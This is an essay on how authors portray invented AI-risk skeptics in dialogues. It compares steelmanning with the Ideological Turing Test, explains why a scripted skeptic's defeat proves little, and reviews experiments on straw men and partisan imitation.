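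Part of the disagreement is about what a conversation is for. *Steelman as the inverse of the Intellectual Turing Test* makes this point. It describes the ITT as a way to build empathy and trust, and steelmanning as something people do for their own benefit, to learn from a view that seems foolish. Davis seems right if the aim is to find out whether later AI models will obey, since the answer doesn't depend on who made the argument, but Bensinger seems right if the aim is to report what skeptics think.

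Davis's comparison with programming also works less well for an invented skeptic. A programmer can run the revised code, and the colleague can object to a bad change, but an author who writes both sides of a dialogue has no skeptic there to object or answer questions. People leave out reasons that seem too obvious or too long to state, so an author who repairs only what skeptics have said may produce a weaker argument than they would give if asked.

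### Whose idea of the strongest argument?

Steelmanners have to decide for themselves which argument is strongest, and they tend to choose arguments that suit their own assumptions. Benny Smith, on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a suggestion that a steelman is the argument for a claim that you "agree with the most". He likes this description because it is more modest and because some people announce a steelman in a tone that implies believers need help to sound sane. One reader thought this condescension was a fatal problem. The reader wrote that steelmanning tempts people to "make up a guy" and work backward to reasoning that would lead him to the view, whereas an ITT directs them to a real person.

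The LessWrong post *Steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning* goes further. It describes a long argument between two intelligent people with very different worldviews. By the time one of them offers a steelman of the other's view, he has probably considered every major argument he can think of for it, so his steelman is one that has already failed to convince him. If she rejects it and returns to her own argument, which he finds weaker, he thinks less of her for insisting on it. Because he doesn't tell her he thinks her argument is stupid, she has no chance to show him why it isn't.

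This is a good account of how a polite conversation can go wrong, but it overgeneralizes. People sometimes change their minds while working out an argument in detail, and they can look up arguments they couldn't have invented. A reader of *In favor of steelmanning* (2023) asks why anyone would improvise a steelman when stronger versions are already in print. An author inventing a skeptic could often make the character's arguments both faithful and strong by reading what skeptics have written.

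There is a little evidence that people are bad at guessing their opponents' reasons. According to a reader of the LessWrong complaint, the philosopher Peter Boghossian finds two people who disagree, has each write down their best reason, and then has each guess what the other wrote. The reader said the guesses are usually wrong, and couldn't remember anyone saying that the other person's guess was better than their own reason. This is one person's recollection of an informal exercise, so we can't use it to estimate how often steelmen differ from an opponent's actual reasons. According to the same discussion, this can happen when you care mostly about one value and your opponent about another. You may "improve" her case by arguing that her policy serves your value, find that it doesn't, and consider the matter closed.

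Henderson (2021), in *Strawmen steelmen and bad faith*, objects to steelmanning out of concern for the person he is arguing with. If someone tells him that raising the minimum wage has no downsides for low-paid workers, he replies that some will lose their jobs. He doesn't then supply a more sophisticated argument for the increase, because that would imply that the person wanted it whatever the reasons. He recalls a talk at which a man in the audience made a weak argument and was nodding along to Henderson's answer. A friend of Henderson's interrupted to say that Henderson should address the better arguments, and the man lost interest. One of Henderson's readers replied that an argument often has an audience, who may want to hear the better argument once the first has failed. The readers of a dialogue are an audience of this kind.

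*In favor of steelmanning* defends the practice while accepting that a steelman may not be faithful. The writer imagines being sad and not liking dogs much, and a friend suggests getting a dog. If the writer tries to pass the friend's ITT, the focus will be on how joyful dogs are, which is unpersuasive to someone who doesn't care for them. But the friend also mentioned that a dog lies next to you and makes the house feel less empty. The writer finds that part appealing and realizes that the answer is to get a cat.

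On this account, "strongest" means strongest "according to you", and the person whose view you started from should see the result as "fanfiction of your idea". The writer recommends aiming at an ITT during the conversation, steelmanning afterward, and being clear about which one you are doing. This answers the charge of misrepresentation as long as people are clear about which one they are doing. For example, the cat was a good idea, but it would be false to say the friend had recommended one.

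A reader objected that the example is almost the opposite of steelmanning, which should look for assumptions that would make the friend's conclusion correct. The reader seems right, since the writer gave up the conclusion and kept one of the reasons. People worried about AI could do the same with the skeptic's objection, rejecting the claim that later models will obey but taking from it the idea that developers should give a model more power only after it has a long record of good behavior. They would learn something from the skeptic without answering the skeptic's objection.

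### The iron man

Improving an argument can also be unfair to the people who criticized the original. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey call this fallacy the iron man. One person makes an argument that can't be defended, and another rebuilds it into a better one, often for an audience.

Their main example is an interview with Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives. The journalist Lesley Stahl asked him how his party's opposition to raising taxes fitted with Ronald Reagan having raised them. Cantor denied that Reagan had, and his spokesperson interrupted to say Stahl was wrong. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that the top income tax rate fell from 70% to 28% under Reagan. That claim is much easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it, and Stahl hadn't denied it. By improving what Cantor said, the blogger made Stahl's correct statement look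 like a mistake.

The same thing could happen to someone who answers the weak man in the table. Suppose a critic points out that a chatbot's promise to accept shutdown is poor evidence of what it would do. An author then writes a dialogue in which the skeptic talks about small steps and careful tests, and presents this as what skeptics had been saying all along. Readers would conclude that the critic had attacked a straw man, although the critic had accurately answered a real argument. Caplan says in *The Straw Man Straw Man* (2015) that criticizing someone for a foolish view isn't straw-manning if that person holds it.

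Aikin and Casey approve of some improvements. In their example, a student complains that nobody could reason behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. The teacher turns this into the more serious objection that our social relations make us who we are. The student didn't quite mean that, but he learns how to argue better. They think an improvement is a mistake when the rebuilt argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed, when it takes time that clearer issues need, when it encourages more bad arguments, or when it makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man. An author could avoid the last problem by saying that the improved argument is new.

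### When one standard rejects what the other accepts

A steelman fails an ITT when it includes something its supposed holders wouldn't say or omits something they would insist on. The steelman about today's models might fail because it relies on special tests. Skeptics who think the ordinary record is good evidence wouldn't make their confidence depend on such tests, and they might take the writer for a safety researcher. They would be right to reject the imitation, but that wouldn't make the argument any weaker.

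An accurate account of people's argument fails as a steelman when the argument has a gap that somebody else could fill. Real skeptics might all recognize the endorsed version as their own, yet it contains no answer to the point about the captive alien. An author who defeats it has answered those skeptics but has not ruled out a better argument for the same conclusion.

If the holders of a view already make the best argument for it, accurately restating that argument meets both standards. A steelman can also come to meet both later, if skeptics read it and adopt it. Someone who had relied on the record might read the argument about small steps and say they had meant this all along. Perhaps they had, but Henderson warns that people are good at rationalizing and may seize on any better argument for what they already want to believe. A skeptic's approval of a steelman is therefore better evidence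 if the skeptic wrote down their reasons before reading it.

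## What does it show when the invented skeptic loses?

When the skeptic in a dialogue runs out of answers, readers may take this as a result, as they would if two real people had debated. In a real debate the side with the worse case is somewhat more likely to run out of answers, so a loss tells the audience a little about who is right. In a dialogue the author decides who runs out. The argument that such a defeat shows nothing goes like this, where the thesis is whatever the author is arguing for:

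1. The author writes the lines on both sides, and so decides who wins.
2. An author who believes the thesis will almost always have the skeptic lose.
3. Such an author would do this whether or not the thesis is true.
4. An event that is as likely when a claim is false as when it is true is no evidence for the claim.
5. So the skeptic's defeat is no evidence for the thesis.

A likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. It is the probability of an event if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that authors who believe AI will probably cause a catastrophe write a win for that view 99% of the time, whether or not they are right. The ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.99, which is 1, and multiplying odds by 1 doesn't change them. A reader who gave the view a 20% chance before seeing the skeptic lose should still give it 20% afterward, even after seeing fifty more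 skeptics lose in the same way.

Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) makes the general point with two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper and then fills the space above with signs that favor box B. Nothing the arguer adds above that line can change how likely it is to be true. A curious inquirer, by contrast, first lists the signs on both boxes and then writes down whatever probability they support. In most dialogues, the skeptic's concession is the bottom line, which the author knew before writing the first objection.

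The third step is the easiest to doubt. Informed people may be more likely to believe the thesis if it is true, so the author's belief can be some evidence. But readers learn what the author believes from the introduction or the byline, and the skeptic's defeat adds no further evidence. An author might also start undecided, let the two characters argue, and publish the dialogue whoever won. If such an author's skeptic lost 80% of the time when the thesis was true and 40% of the time when it was false, the ratio would be 2, and the reader at 20% should move to about 33%. A reader would need some reason to think the author worked that way, such as earlier dialogues in which the skeptic won.

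### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky, who has written many dialogues himself, named a closely related mistake in a 2003 talk. LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for fiction. In the main source, his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people's first response was to mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They treated the films as if they were historical cases from another planet, though they didn't believe they were prophecies.

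Yudkowsky had nearly made the same mistake. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone said that the novelist Vernor Vinge seemed to disagree. The evidence was that Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveler in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realized that Tunç didn't exist. He could say only that Vinge "chose to depict Tunç as crippled", for reasons that might have had nothing to do with Vinge's forecast.

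Every line in a dialogue is the author's choice. When the skeptic has no answer, the author chose not to provide one. The author may have thought that no good answer exists, may not have known of one, or may have wanted to end the scene. The skeptic's silence is therefore mostly evidence about the author.

The essay gives two further reasons for caution. First, stories can't use probability distributions. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 45%, but a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details. A dialogue has the same limitation, since ten real skeptics might give six different replies to the author's best point, but the character gives only one. Second, fiction sets the terms of discussion. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the work of finding out which possibilities deserve attention. Yudkowsky thinks the worst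 effect is that other people's imaginations stop us from using our own. A reader who has watched a skeptic make four objections may not think to look for others.

### What is left when the ending doesn't count

LessWrong's *Dialogue (format)* says, though, that the conversation in a dialogue is fictional but the subject matter is not. When Supporter quotes Pause AI in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, anyone can check the quotation, and it counts for as much as it would in an ordinary article. The same goes for the reasoning. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing an argument merely because a clever arguer made it, since if the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

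But the author also chose which arguments to include. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) illustrates the problem with a coin that is equally likely to favor heads or tails, and lands on the favored side two-thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favors heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

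The probability that the coin favors heads depends heavily on how the speaker chose which three flips to report. If the speaker picked them before seeing any results, the probability is 89%. If the speaker looked at all ten flips and picked three heads at random, it is only about 59%, because a coin that favors tails will still give at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time. If the speaker reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is about 6%.

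An author can make the skeptic lose by including only objections that the author can answer. Suppose there are ten serious objections to the thesis, and only three have good answers. A dialogue limited to those three will show the thesis winning every exchange, and each answer may be sound, but the reader won't see the seven objections that lack a good answer.

Courts deal with this problem by hearing both sides, so that somebody has a motive to bring up each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks that in a simple case like the two boxes, two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer. An invented dialogue looks like a hearing of both sides, but the same author writes both speakers. How much that matters depends on the reader. A committed skeptic probably already knows the skeptics' best arguments, and so can't escape an awkward point by supposing that some unknown reply exists.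 A newcomer who has heard only one side has good reason to suppose that one does.

A persuasive case is harder to write for a false claim than for a true one, so a persuasive dialogue is some evidence for its conclusion. But that evidence comes from the arguments, not from the skeptic's defeat. Anyone could write a dialogue in which an astronomer admits that the earth is flat, but it would be much harder to write arguments that persuaded a real astronomer.

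A skeptic's point that nobody in the dialogue answers is more informative than the skeptic's loss, because the author had a motive to answer it. Suppose authors leave a point unanswered 5% of the time when they know a good answer and 40% when they don't. Then an unanswered point multiplies the odds that the author knows no good answer by 8. The factor would be lower for an author who leaves a few points unanswered to look fair.

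### Which standard does a character owe?

The invented skeptic's defeat proves nothing, so whether the character is good enough depends on what the author uses it for. Depending on that use, a weak argument can suit the character better than a strong one.

A character named after a real person should represent that person's views accurately, because readers will form beliefs about what the person thinks, and those beliefs should be true. This applies even if the person's argument is poor and the author could improve it. An author who wants to answer the improved version can give it to another character, or say plainly that the named person never made it.

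A character who stands for a camp, such as opponents of a pause, should share the main beliefs that the camp's position depends on, but doesn't have to share its tastes or way of speaking. If most members oppose a pause because they doubt that inspectors could enforce it, a character who opposes it out of love for gadgets doesn't represent them, despite reaching the same conclusion. Camps also disagree internally. Some skeptics think superintelligence is very far off, and others expect it soon but think people will be able to control it. An author who gives both beliefs to one character will make that character look confused, though each group of real skeptics has a consistent view. The author could avoid this by writing two characters or by saying which group the character belongs to.

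A foil written for beginners should be confused in the ways real beginners are. It can be badly wrong, but it fails if no beginner makes the same mistake or if it accepts an answer sooner than a beginner would. If real beginners would ask "but couldn't we just switch it off?" again in slightly different words, the foil should too.

An author who uses an invented skeptic's defeat as proof that a thesis survives criticism needs to steelman the skeptic's case. The claim covers the best criticism as well as the usual kind, so a faithful portrait of the average skeptic isn't enough. Even a steelman supports the claim only to the extent that the answers to it are good, and only if the author looked hard for better objections.

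Authors don't always keep a skeptic in one role. An author might write a foil, let the foil lose, and then remark that nobody has ever refuted the thesis. If critics say the skeptic was too weak, the author can fairly reply that the dialogue was for beginners, but that means withdrawing the remark. The author's conclusion from the dialogue is a better guide to the character's role than the author's label for the character. Alexander's Opponent, for example, shows a way of arguing that Alexander finds common, so he should portray people who argue that way accurately. He would need a steelman if he had concluded from Opponent's defeat that a pause is wise.

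### In defense of weak skeptics

There is a good case for writing skeptics who argue badly. Bad objections are common, and they can influence votes and laws. If a thousand people have an easily corrected misunderstanding and ten have a subtle doubt, an author who has time to address only one may do more good by correcting the misunderstanding. People who hold a common bad objection also deserve an answer to it. If the author replies only to a cleverer argument than theirs, these people keep their original reason and may think nobody can answer it.

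The defense covers only how useful an answer is, not what it proves. Suppose 80% of the people who reject a thesis do so for a bad reason and the other 20% for a good one. An author who refutes the bad reason has shown only that most opponents' reasoning is mistaken. They may still be right to reject the thesis, because one sound objection is enough to refute it, however few people know that objection. Bad arguments are common against both true and false claims, so finding another one is very weak evidence about whether the thesis is true. An author who has answered a common objection can say that it fails, but needs to answer the best objections before saying that the objections fail in general.

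### Do audiences notice?

An unfairly written skeptic would do less harm if readers could spot the distortion. Experiments on straw man arguments suggest that people notice distortion fairly well when they can see the original statement, but that noticing it doesn't necessarily make the speaker less persuasive.

*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It reports three preregistered experiments with 200 people each. Participants read six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B restated those arguments accurately, misrepresented them, or didn't restate them at all, then gave an argument for the other charity. B's own argument was the same in every version. Each participant saw all three kinds of reply, but never two versions of the same exchange.

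In a pretest, 81 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how accurately B had represented A. The accurate restatements averaged 4.88 and the distorted ones 2.54. People could tell them apart, but on average they rated the accurate ones less than a point above the midpoint.

| What participants rated, from 1 to 7 | Misrepresentation compared with accurate restatement | Misrepresentation compared with no restatement |
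|---|---|---|
| Speaker B's trustworthiness | 0.39 lower | 0.35 lower |
| Reasonableness of B's reply | 0.74 lower | 0.67 lower |
| Persuasiveness of B's case | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The kind of reply also made no significant difference to which charity participants said they would choose for a $1,000 donation. Younis suggests that participants judged B's conduct separately from the argument for B's charity, which seems sensible. The sample was large enough to give a good chance of detecting differences of about 0.2 points, but a smaller effect on persuasion could have gone unnoticed.

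Restating the opponent fairly brought no measurable benefit over saying nothing about the opponent. Younis had predicted, based on Rapoport and Dennett's advice, that it would make Speaker B seem more trustworthy. But their advice was mainly about winning over the opponent, and the participants were bystanders. Speaker B also never rebutted Speaker A's arguments after restating them. Younis cites earlier research in which messages that mentioned and refuted opposing arguments were more credible and persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that only mentioned them did no better, at least outside advertising.

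Distortion may work better on people who aren't paying close attention. As Younis reports, Bizer and colleagues (2009) asked people to choose between two fictitious candidates, one of whom used a straw man in some versions. Overall, the straw man made no difference. It helped the candidate when participants believed the election was in a distant state, but not when they believed it was in their own. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly.

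*What makes a straw man acceptable?* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019) reports three experiments in which people accepted a straw man more readily when it distorted the reason someone gave than when it distorted the position itself. They also accepted it more readily when it echoed what the person explicitly said rather than what the person implied, and when the speaker left out the French word *puisque* ("since"), which signals that the reason belongs to someone else. The finding about reasons is a problem for readers of dialogues, because an invented skeptic often has the right conclusion and the wrong reasons, and people seem to accept that kind of distortion more readily.

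Schumann (2022) tested whether people see a straw man as an attack in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* Two groups of French speakers, of 37 and 38 people, each read 40 short dialogues. In one, Barbara says that young parents need more support because children are expensive. Alexandre gives either a fair reply, that the family allowance should rise because parents are under economic pressure, or a straw man, that it should rise since "it is only about the money". Participants rated how far Alexandre agreed with Barbara on a 6-point scale. His agreement with her proposal averaged 4.65 after the fair reply and 4.42 after the straw man. His agreement with her reason averaged 4.65 after the fair reply and 4.04 after the straw man.

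Schumann concludes that people are not easily fooled. The differences were statistically clear, but the first was small and the second modest. Even when Alexandre's reply was a straw man, participants thought on average that he mostly agreed with Barbara. This may be partly because his reply, read literally, supports her proposal. Either way, many participants seem to have missed how hostile it was.

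Readers' politics can also distort their judgment of an invented skeptic. In *Fallacies and biases* (2024), Seremeta, Flecken and Andone studied straw men in political arguments using a memory task, a rating task and interviews. They report signs of ideological bias when people deliberate about such arguments, and a gap between how people rate an argument and whether they can identify its fallacy. A reader might therefore dislike a dialogue without being able to say what is wrong with its skeptic, or enjoy it without looking for flaws.

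In the experiments by Younis and by Schumann, participants read the original statement just before the distorted one. Readers of a dialogue about AI risk rarely do, so they probably notice distortion less often than Younis's participants did and lose less trust in the author. The author may also gain by raising and refuting an objection. The research Younis cites compared refuting opposing arguments with ignoring them. If readers can't tell a weak objection from a strong one, refuting the weak one may impress them just as much.

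## How well do people imitate their opponents when tested?

If authors rarely distorted skeptics, it would matter less that readers fail to notice. Leah Libresco's contests showed that some atheists and Christians can pass for each other, but she tested only a handful of volunteers. Researchers have since tested larger numbers of people, with results that seem to conflict. In Britain, people on both sides of three disputes wrote reasons that their opponents accepted more often than not. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans imitated each other so well that readers couldn't pick out the fakes. But American partisans did badly at giving the other side's arguments about health care.

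### Reasons that opponents accept

For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people online, 100 from each side of disputes about veganism, Covid vaccines and Brexit. Each person imagined chatting with someone on their own side and wrote three reasons that person might give for their position, then did the same for someone on the other side. The task called for fidelity rather than steelmanning, because participants had to write what the other person might say, not the best argument.

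Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side, then rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated each reason on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). An imitation passed or failed according to the ratings of people who really held the view.

The researchers used two pass criteria. On the absolute criterion, an imitation passed if the rater chose 6 ("agree") or 7 ("strongly agree"). The relative criterion depended on how much people on the same side agreed with each other. Leavers, for example, rated one another's reasons for Brexit 5.23 on average, which rounds to 5, so a Remainer's imitation of a Leaver passed if a Leaver rated it 5 or higher.

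All the ratings in this table come from people who hold the imitated view.

| Who imitated whom | Average for genuine reasons | Average for imitations | Passed, absolute | Passed, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans imitating non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans imitating vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters imitating opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents imitating supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
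| Leavers imitating Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers imitating Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

On the absolute criterion, non-vegans seem to understand vegans far better than vegans understand them. But non-vegans were lukewarm even about each other's reasons. Their average rating of 4.49 rounds to 4, "neither agree nor disagree", so on the relative criterion a vegan's imitation passed even if a non-vegan had no opinion about it. Vegans agree strongly with one another, so a non-vegan's imitation had to reach 6 on either criterion. Both sides scored 71% on the relative criterion, but the standards were very different. In the vaccine figures, 5.57 rounds to 6, so the two criteria should give vaccine supporters the same pass rate, but the paper reports 49% and 54%.

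Brand and colleagues leave open whether a pass rate of 64% is good. It is hard to judge because the pass mark is close to the average score for genuine reasons, so plenty of genuine reasons must also fail. The averages are easier to interpret. In every group, imitations scored lower on average than genuine reasons, by between 0.03 points for vegans and 0.75 for vaccine opponents. Most people came fairly close to what the other side accepts but fell slightly short.

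People can also agree with a reason that isn't why they hold their view. Non-vegans rated the vegans' reasons for veganism 4.55 on average, slightly higher than their own side's reasons against it. If agreement were the only measure, a vegan could have imitated a non-vegan slightly better by arguing for veganism. An invented skeptic of AI risk could pass the same way by saying only that AI could do a lot of good. Nearly every real skeptic would agree, but so would most people who are worried about the risk, and a character who offered only that reason would resemble hardly anyone. A test of agreement can catch statements that skeptics reject, but it can't show whether the character has left out the reason skeptics care about most.

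Brand and colleagues expected people to do better if they often read about the topic or often discussed it with people who disagreed, but found no sign of either effect. For vaccines, people who had such discussions in most months or more often were, if anything, slightly less likely to pass. On the absolute criterion, the same was true of reading and discussion about veganism, although that may only be because vegans do more of both and faced the harder raters. The study relied on people's own estimates of how often they talked and didn't measure how well they listened. Still, years of arguing with skeptics may not make an author good at writing one.

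A low opinion of the other side also seems to matter little. People who passed were less likely to think their opponents ignorant or immoral, but the difference was usually small. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed, but under the relative criterion the gap shrank to 58% versus 56%.

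### The insults that raters never saw

Before showing the reasons to anyone, Brand and colleagues rewrote them all in the first person, so that "they might be scared of needles" became "I am scared of needles". They also removed sarcastic and derogatory comments, which many of the reasons contained. For example, one writer had described an opponent of vaccines as "one of those idiots" who expect to become magnetic or to have trackers in them, and raters saw "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me."

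Removing the contempt was sensible, because the researchers wanted to know whether people could state the other side's reasons, and an insult would have given the writer away. But it means the pass rates describe imitations that somebody else had edited. Nobody removes the contempt for readers of a published dialogue. They meet Yudkowsky's chess player, Mr. Humman, with his vanity intact, and a real skeptic might reject him for that alone. Unedited fiction would probably do worse than the edited reasons did, but we can't tell how much worse without ratings of the unedited reasons.

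Editing out the insults also doesn't correct the beliefs attributed to opponents. The remark about magnets and trackers is just as odd without the word "idiots", and most people who declined the vaccine presumably had other reasons. Similarly, a skeptic in a dialogue may hold beliefs that few real skeptics do, even after the author removes every sneer.

### Could anyone spot the pretenders?

Caplan's original test judged sincerity rather than agreement. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols, ran a written version in 2019 and published the results in Experimental History in 2024 as *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. They had 902 Democrats and Republicans write at least 100 words from a randomly assigned opening, either "I'm a REPUBLICAN because…" or "I'm a DEMOCRAT because…", so about half the writers told the truth and the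 rest pretended. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them.

Then 746 other Democrats and Republicans each read 16 of the statements and guessed which were real, earning up to $4 for correct answers. They did no better than chance. Democrats couldn't tell real Democrats from Republicans pretending to be Democrats, and Republicans couldn't spot Democrats posing as Republicans. Readers were no better at judging statements from their own party than from the other.

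The researchers measured this with d-prime, a statistic that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to give one answer. Let H be the share of real statements that a reader calls real, and F the share of fake statements that the reader calls real. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52, and 30% becomes about −0.52. A trusting reader who calls 70% of the real statements real, and also 70% of the fakes, has a d-prime of 0. That reader recognized most of the sincere writers but has no ability to distinguish them from the pretenders. A reader who calls 70% of the real statements and only 30% of the fakes real has a d-prime of about 1.05.

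Readers were close to chance at telling real statements from fake ones, with d-primes near zero for every kind of statement. They also judged statements to be real too often. Democrats were more suspicious of people who claimed to be Republicans, but suspected the sincere ones as much as the fakes. The pretenders didn't give themselves away by sounding halfhearted or by overdoing it, since readers thought the fake Republicans sounded just as Republican as the real ones.

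On average, writers correctly predicted how many readers would believe them, but those who expected to do well did hardly any better than those who didn't. Among Republicans, there was borderline evidence that expectations predicted success. Strong partisans wrote fakes as convincing as those of moderates, and having friends or relatives in the other party made little difference. If this carries over to fiction, an author's belief that they were fair to the skeptic is poor evidence that they were. But these writers had one attempt and no feedback, and an author whose earlier dialogues drew complaints from skeptics may be a better judge.

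The real and fake statements did differ, though, in ways that human readers missed. The researchers tried several kinds of statistical model to tell them apart. Some did no better than chance, but one, a form of regression that picks out the most useful features of a text, was right about 70% of the time. That is a d-prime of about 1.05 if it did equally well on real and fake statements. Combining it with a language model called BERT improved the results further.

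Those traces may have little to do with understanding. One of the blog's readers tried an online version of the test and correctly identified a statement as real because it was long and rambling and contained a very specific local anecdote. A pretender could know everything Republicans believe and still not think of adding such an anecdote. But the traces could also include a favorite argument that pretenders tend to leave out, and we can't tell which from the 70% figure.

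Another reader objected that this wasn't a Turing test, since anybody can write "I am a Republican" and nobody could ask questions. The objection is fair, because a pretender is unlikely to make many mistakes in a hundred words of familiar opinion. Experimental History suggests that pretenders might be exposed if they had to write 1,000 words or answer questions, but that sincere people might also start to look suspicious.

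### When the imitations were poor

Mike Yeomans's *The straw man effect* (2022) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, finding that partisans showed only a limited ability to reproduce their opponents' perspective and to tell genuine arguments from imitations. Yeomans asked partisans on both sides of the American health care debate to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the health insurance law that Barack Obama signed in 2010. They had an incentive to do it well. He then used language-processing algorithms to compare their accounts of the other side with what people on that side wrote.

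People who knew more about politics gave better accounts of their own side's arguments but not of their opponents', so the gap widened with knowledge. This is worrying for dialogues about AI risk, because their authors have often thought about the subject for years. If the same pattern holds, the character who shares the author's view will make detailed arguments that already account for exceptions, while the skeptic will say what any casual observer would have written. Readers may then wrongly attribute the difference to the positions themselves.

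The imitations in Yeomans's experiment were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments, whereas most people expect a straw man to be more extreme. This fits the complaint that Simplicia, the skeptic in Zack Davis's dialogue, "concedes too much". An author who finds a position hard to believe may write a milder version of it. For example, the invented skeptic may accept that superintelligence would be dangerous and dispute only when it will arrive, when many of the people the skeptic stands for think the idea is confused from the start.

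An older experiment found the opposite tendency. Econlib (2013) quotes Clark McCauley's account of a 1972 study by Dawes, Singer and Lemons, who asked students for and against the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical "hawk" and a typical "dove" on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then judged the statements attributed to their own side. Hawks thought that 16 of the doves' 40 statements went too far, compared with 11 of the 40 that came from fellow hawks. Doves thought the same of 9 of the hawks' 40 statements and 8 of the 40 that came from fellow doves. McCauley concludes that doves exaggerated the typical hawk's views, but with only 40 statements in each group, a gap of five could easily be chance. Hawks also found more than a quarter of their own side's statements too extreme. A reader who checks an invented skeptic only for exaggeration will miss distortion that makes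 the skeptic too mild, which may be harder to see because it looks like courtesy.

### Why the results differ

The two American experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, people had trouble telling real statements from fakes, while computer analysis could find differences between them. Mastroianni and his colleagues count an imitation as a success if it fools readers, while Yeomans's main result is about whether the imitation matches the genuine arguments. A person can do well by one standard and badly by the other if readers don't know their own side's arguments in much detail or don't notice what is missing.

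Experimental History offers two other explanations. The topics were different, and listing arguments is a different task from writing a whole statement. The second can't be the whole explanation, because Brand's participants also wrote lists and did fairly well. The exact question may matter more. Brand asked for reasons an opponent *might* give, and Yeomans asked for the *most common* ones. Suppose nearly all opponents of a law agree that its website works badly, but few would mention it. Naming the website would then answer Brand's question well but not Yeomans's. An author who wants an invented skeptic to stand for a whole camp has to give the camp's most common reasons, as Yeomans asked participants to do.

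The topic probably matters too. Mastroianni points out that all Americans constantly hear about Democrats and Republicans and know which party supports abortion rights and which wants less immigration. The arguments about a health insurance law are more technical, and people hear them less often. Brand's relative pass rates also varied by topic, from 54% for vaccines to 71% for veganism, though much of that difference may be due to the low mark vegans had to reach.

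The same kind of people can look much less knowledgeable about their opponents when asked for numbers instead of words. In one of the experiments in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Democrats and Republicans answered six questions about environmental values, then estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer. Both sides were wrong, Democrats by much more. Mastroianni distrusts such results because researchers tend to choose questions on which they expect large errors, and because people may exaggerate their opponents' views to express dislike. Those are good reasons for caution, but both kinds of result could be right, because a person can imitate one Republican convincingly without knowing how many Republicans think that way. Likewise, an author might invent a skeptic whom every real skeptic would recognize as one of their own, and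 still be quite wrong about how many of them agree with the character.

### From a hundred words to a long dialogue

None of these experiments tested arguments about AI risk, and specialists who write dialogues may imitate their opponents better or worse than the participants did. Brand's participants spent about ten minutes on the whole task, while a specialist can spend weeks, read what skeptics have published and show them a draft. But arguments about AI risk are less familiar than those of the political parties, and an expert skeptic may spot a technical mistake that an ordinary partisan would miss. Mastroianni's writers also earned money by convincing readers that they were sincere, whereas most dialogue writers hope to convince readers that the skeptic's opponent is right.

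The biggest difference is that a character in a dialogue has to reply, while every imitation in the experiments by Brand, Mastroianni and Yeomans was an opening statement. Nobody had to decide what a vegan would say after a good objection, which points she would concede, or when she would change the subject.

*The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) reports an experiment closer to a real exchange. Students debated in pairs. Both held the same opinion on an issue such as abortion, but one had to argue against it. They had 25 minutes to prepare and 25 minutes to debate in an anonymous text chat. Other participants then read the transcript and judged who was pretending and who had the better argument. Debaters had to seem both sincere and persuasive to earn the full bonus, so they had a reason to represent the side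 they argued both faithfully and strongly.

The pretender's debating partner did not hold the imitated view either. The two students shared an opinion, and one defended it while the other argued against it. Invented dialogues are similar, because an author on one side writes both characters. Such a partner can press the pretender for answers but may not notice answers that no real believer would give.

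Gamba and colleagues mainly studied whether the exercise makes people less hostile to their opponents. They also found that debaters who argued the other side moved toward its view by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and were still about 0.5 points closer roughly two weeks later. Debaters whom the judges found sincere or persuasive didn't reliably move more than the rest. So a convincing skeptic in a dialogue isn't evidence that its author has come to take the skeptic's view more seriously.

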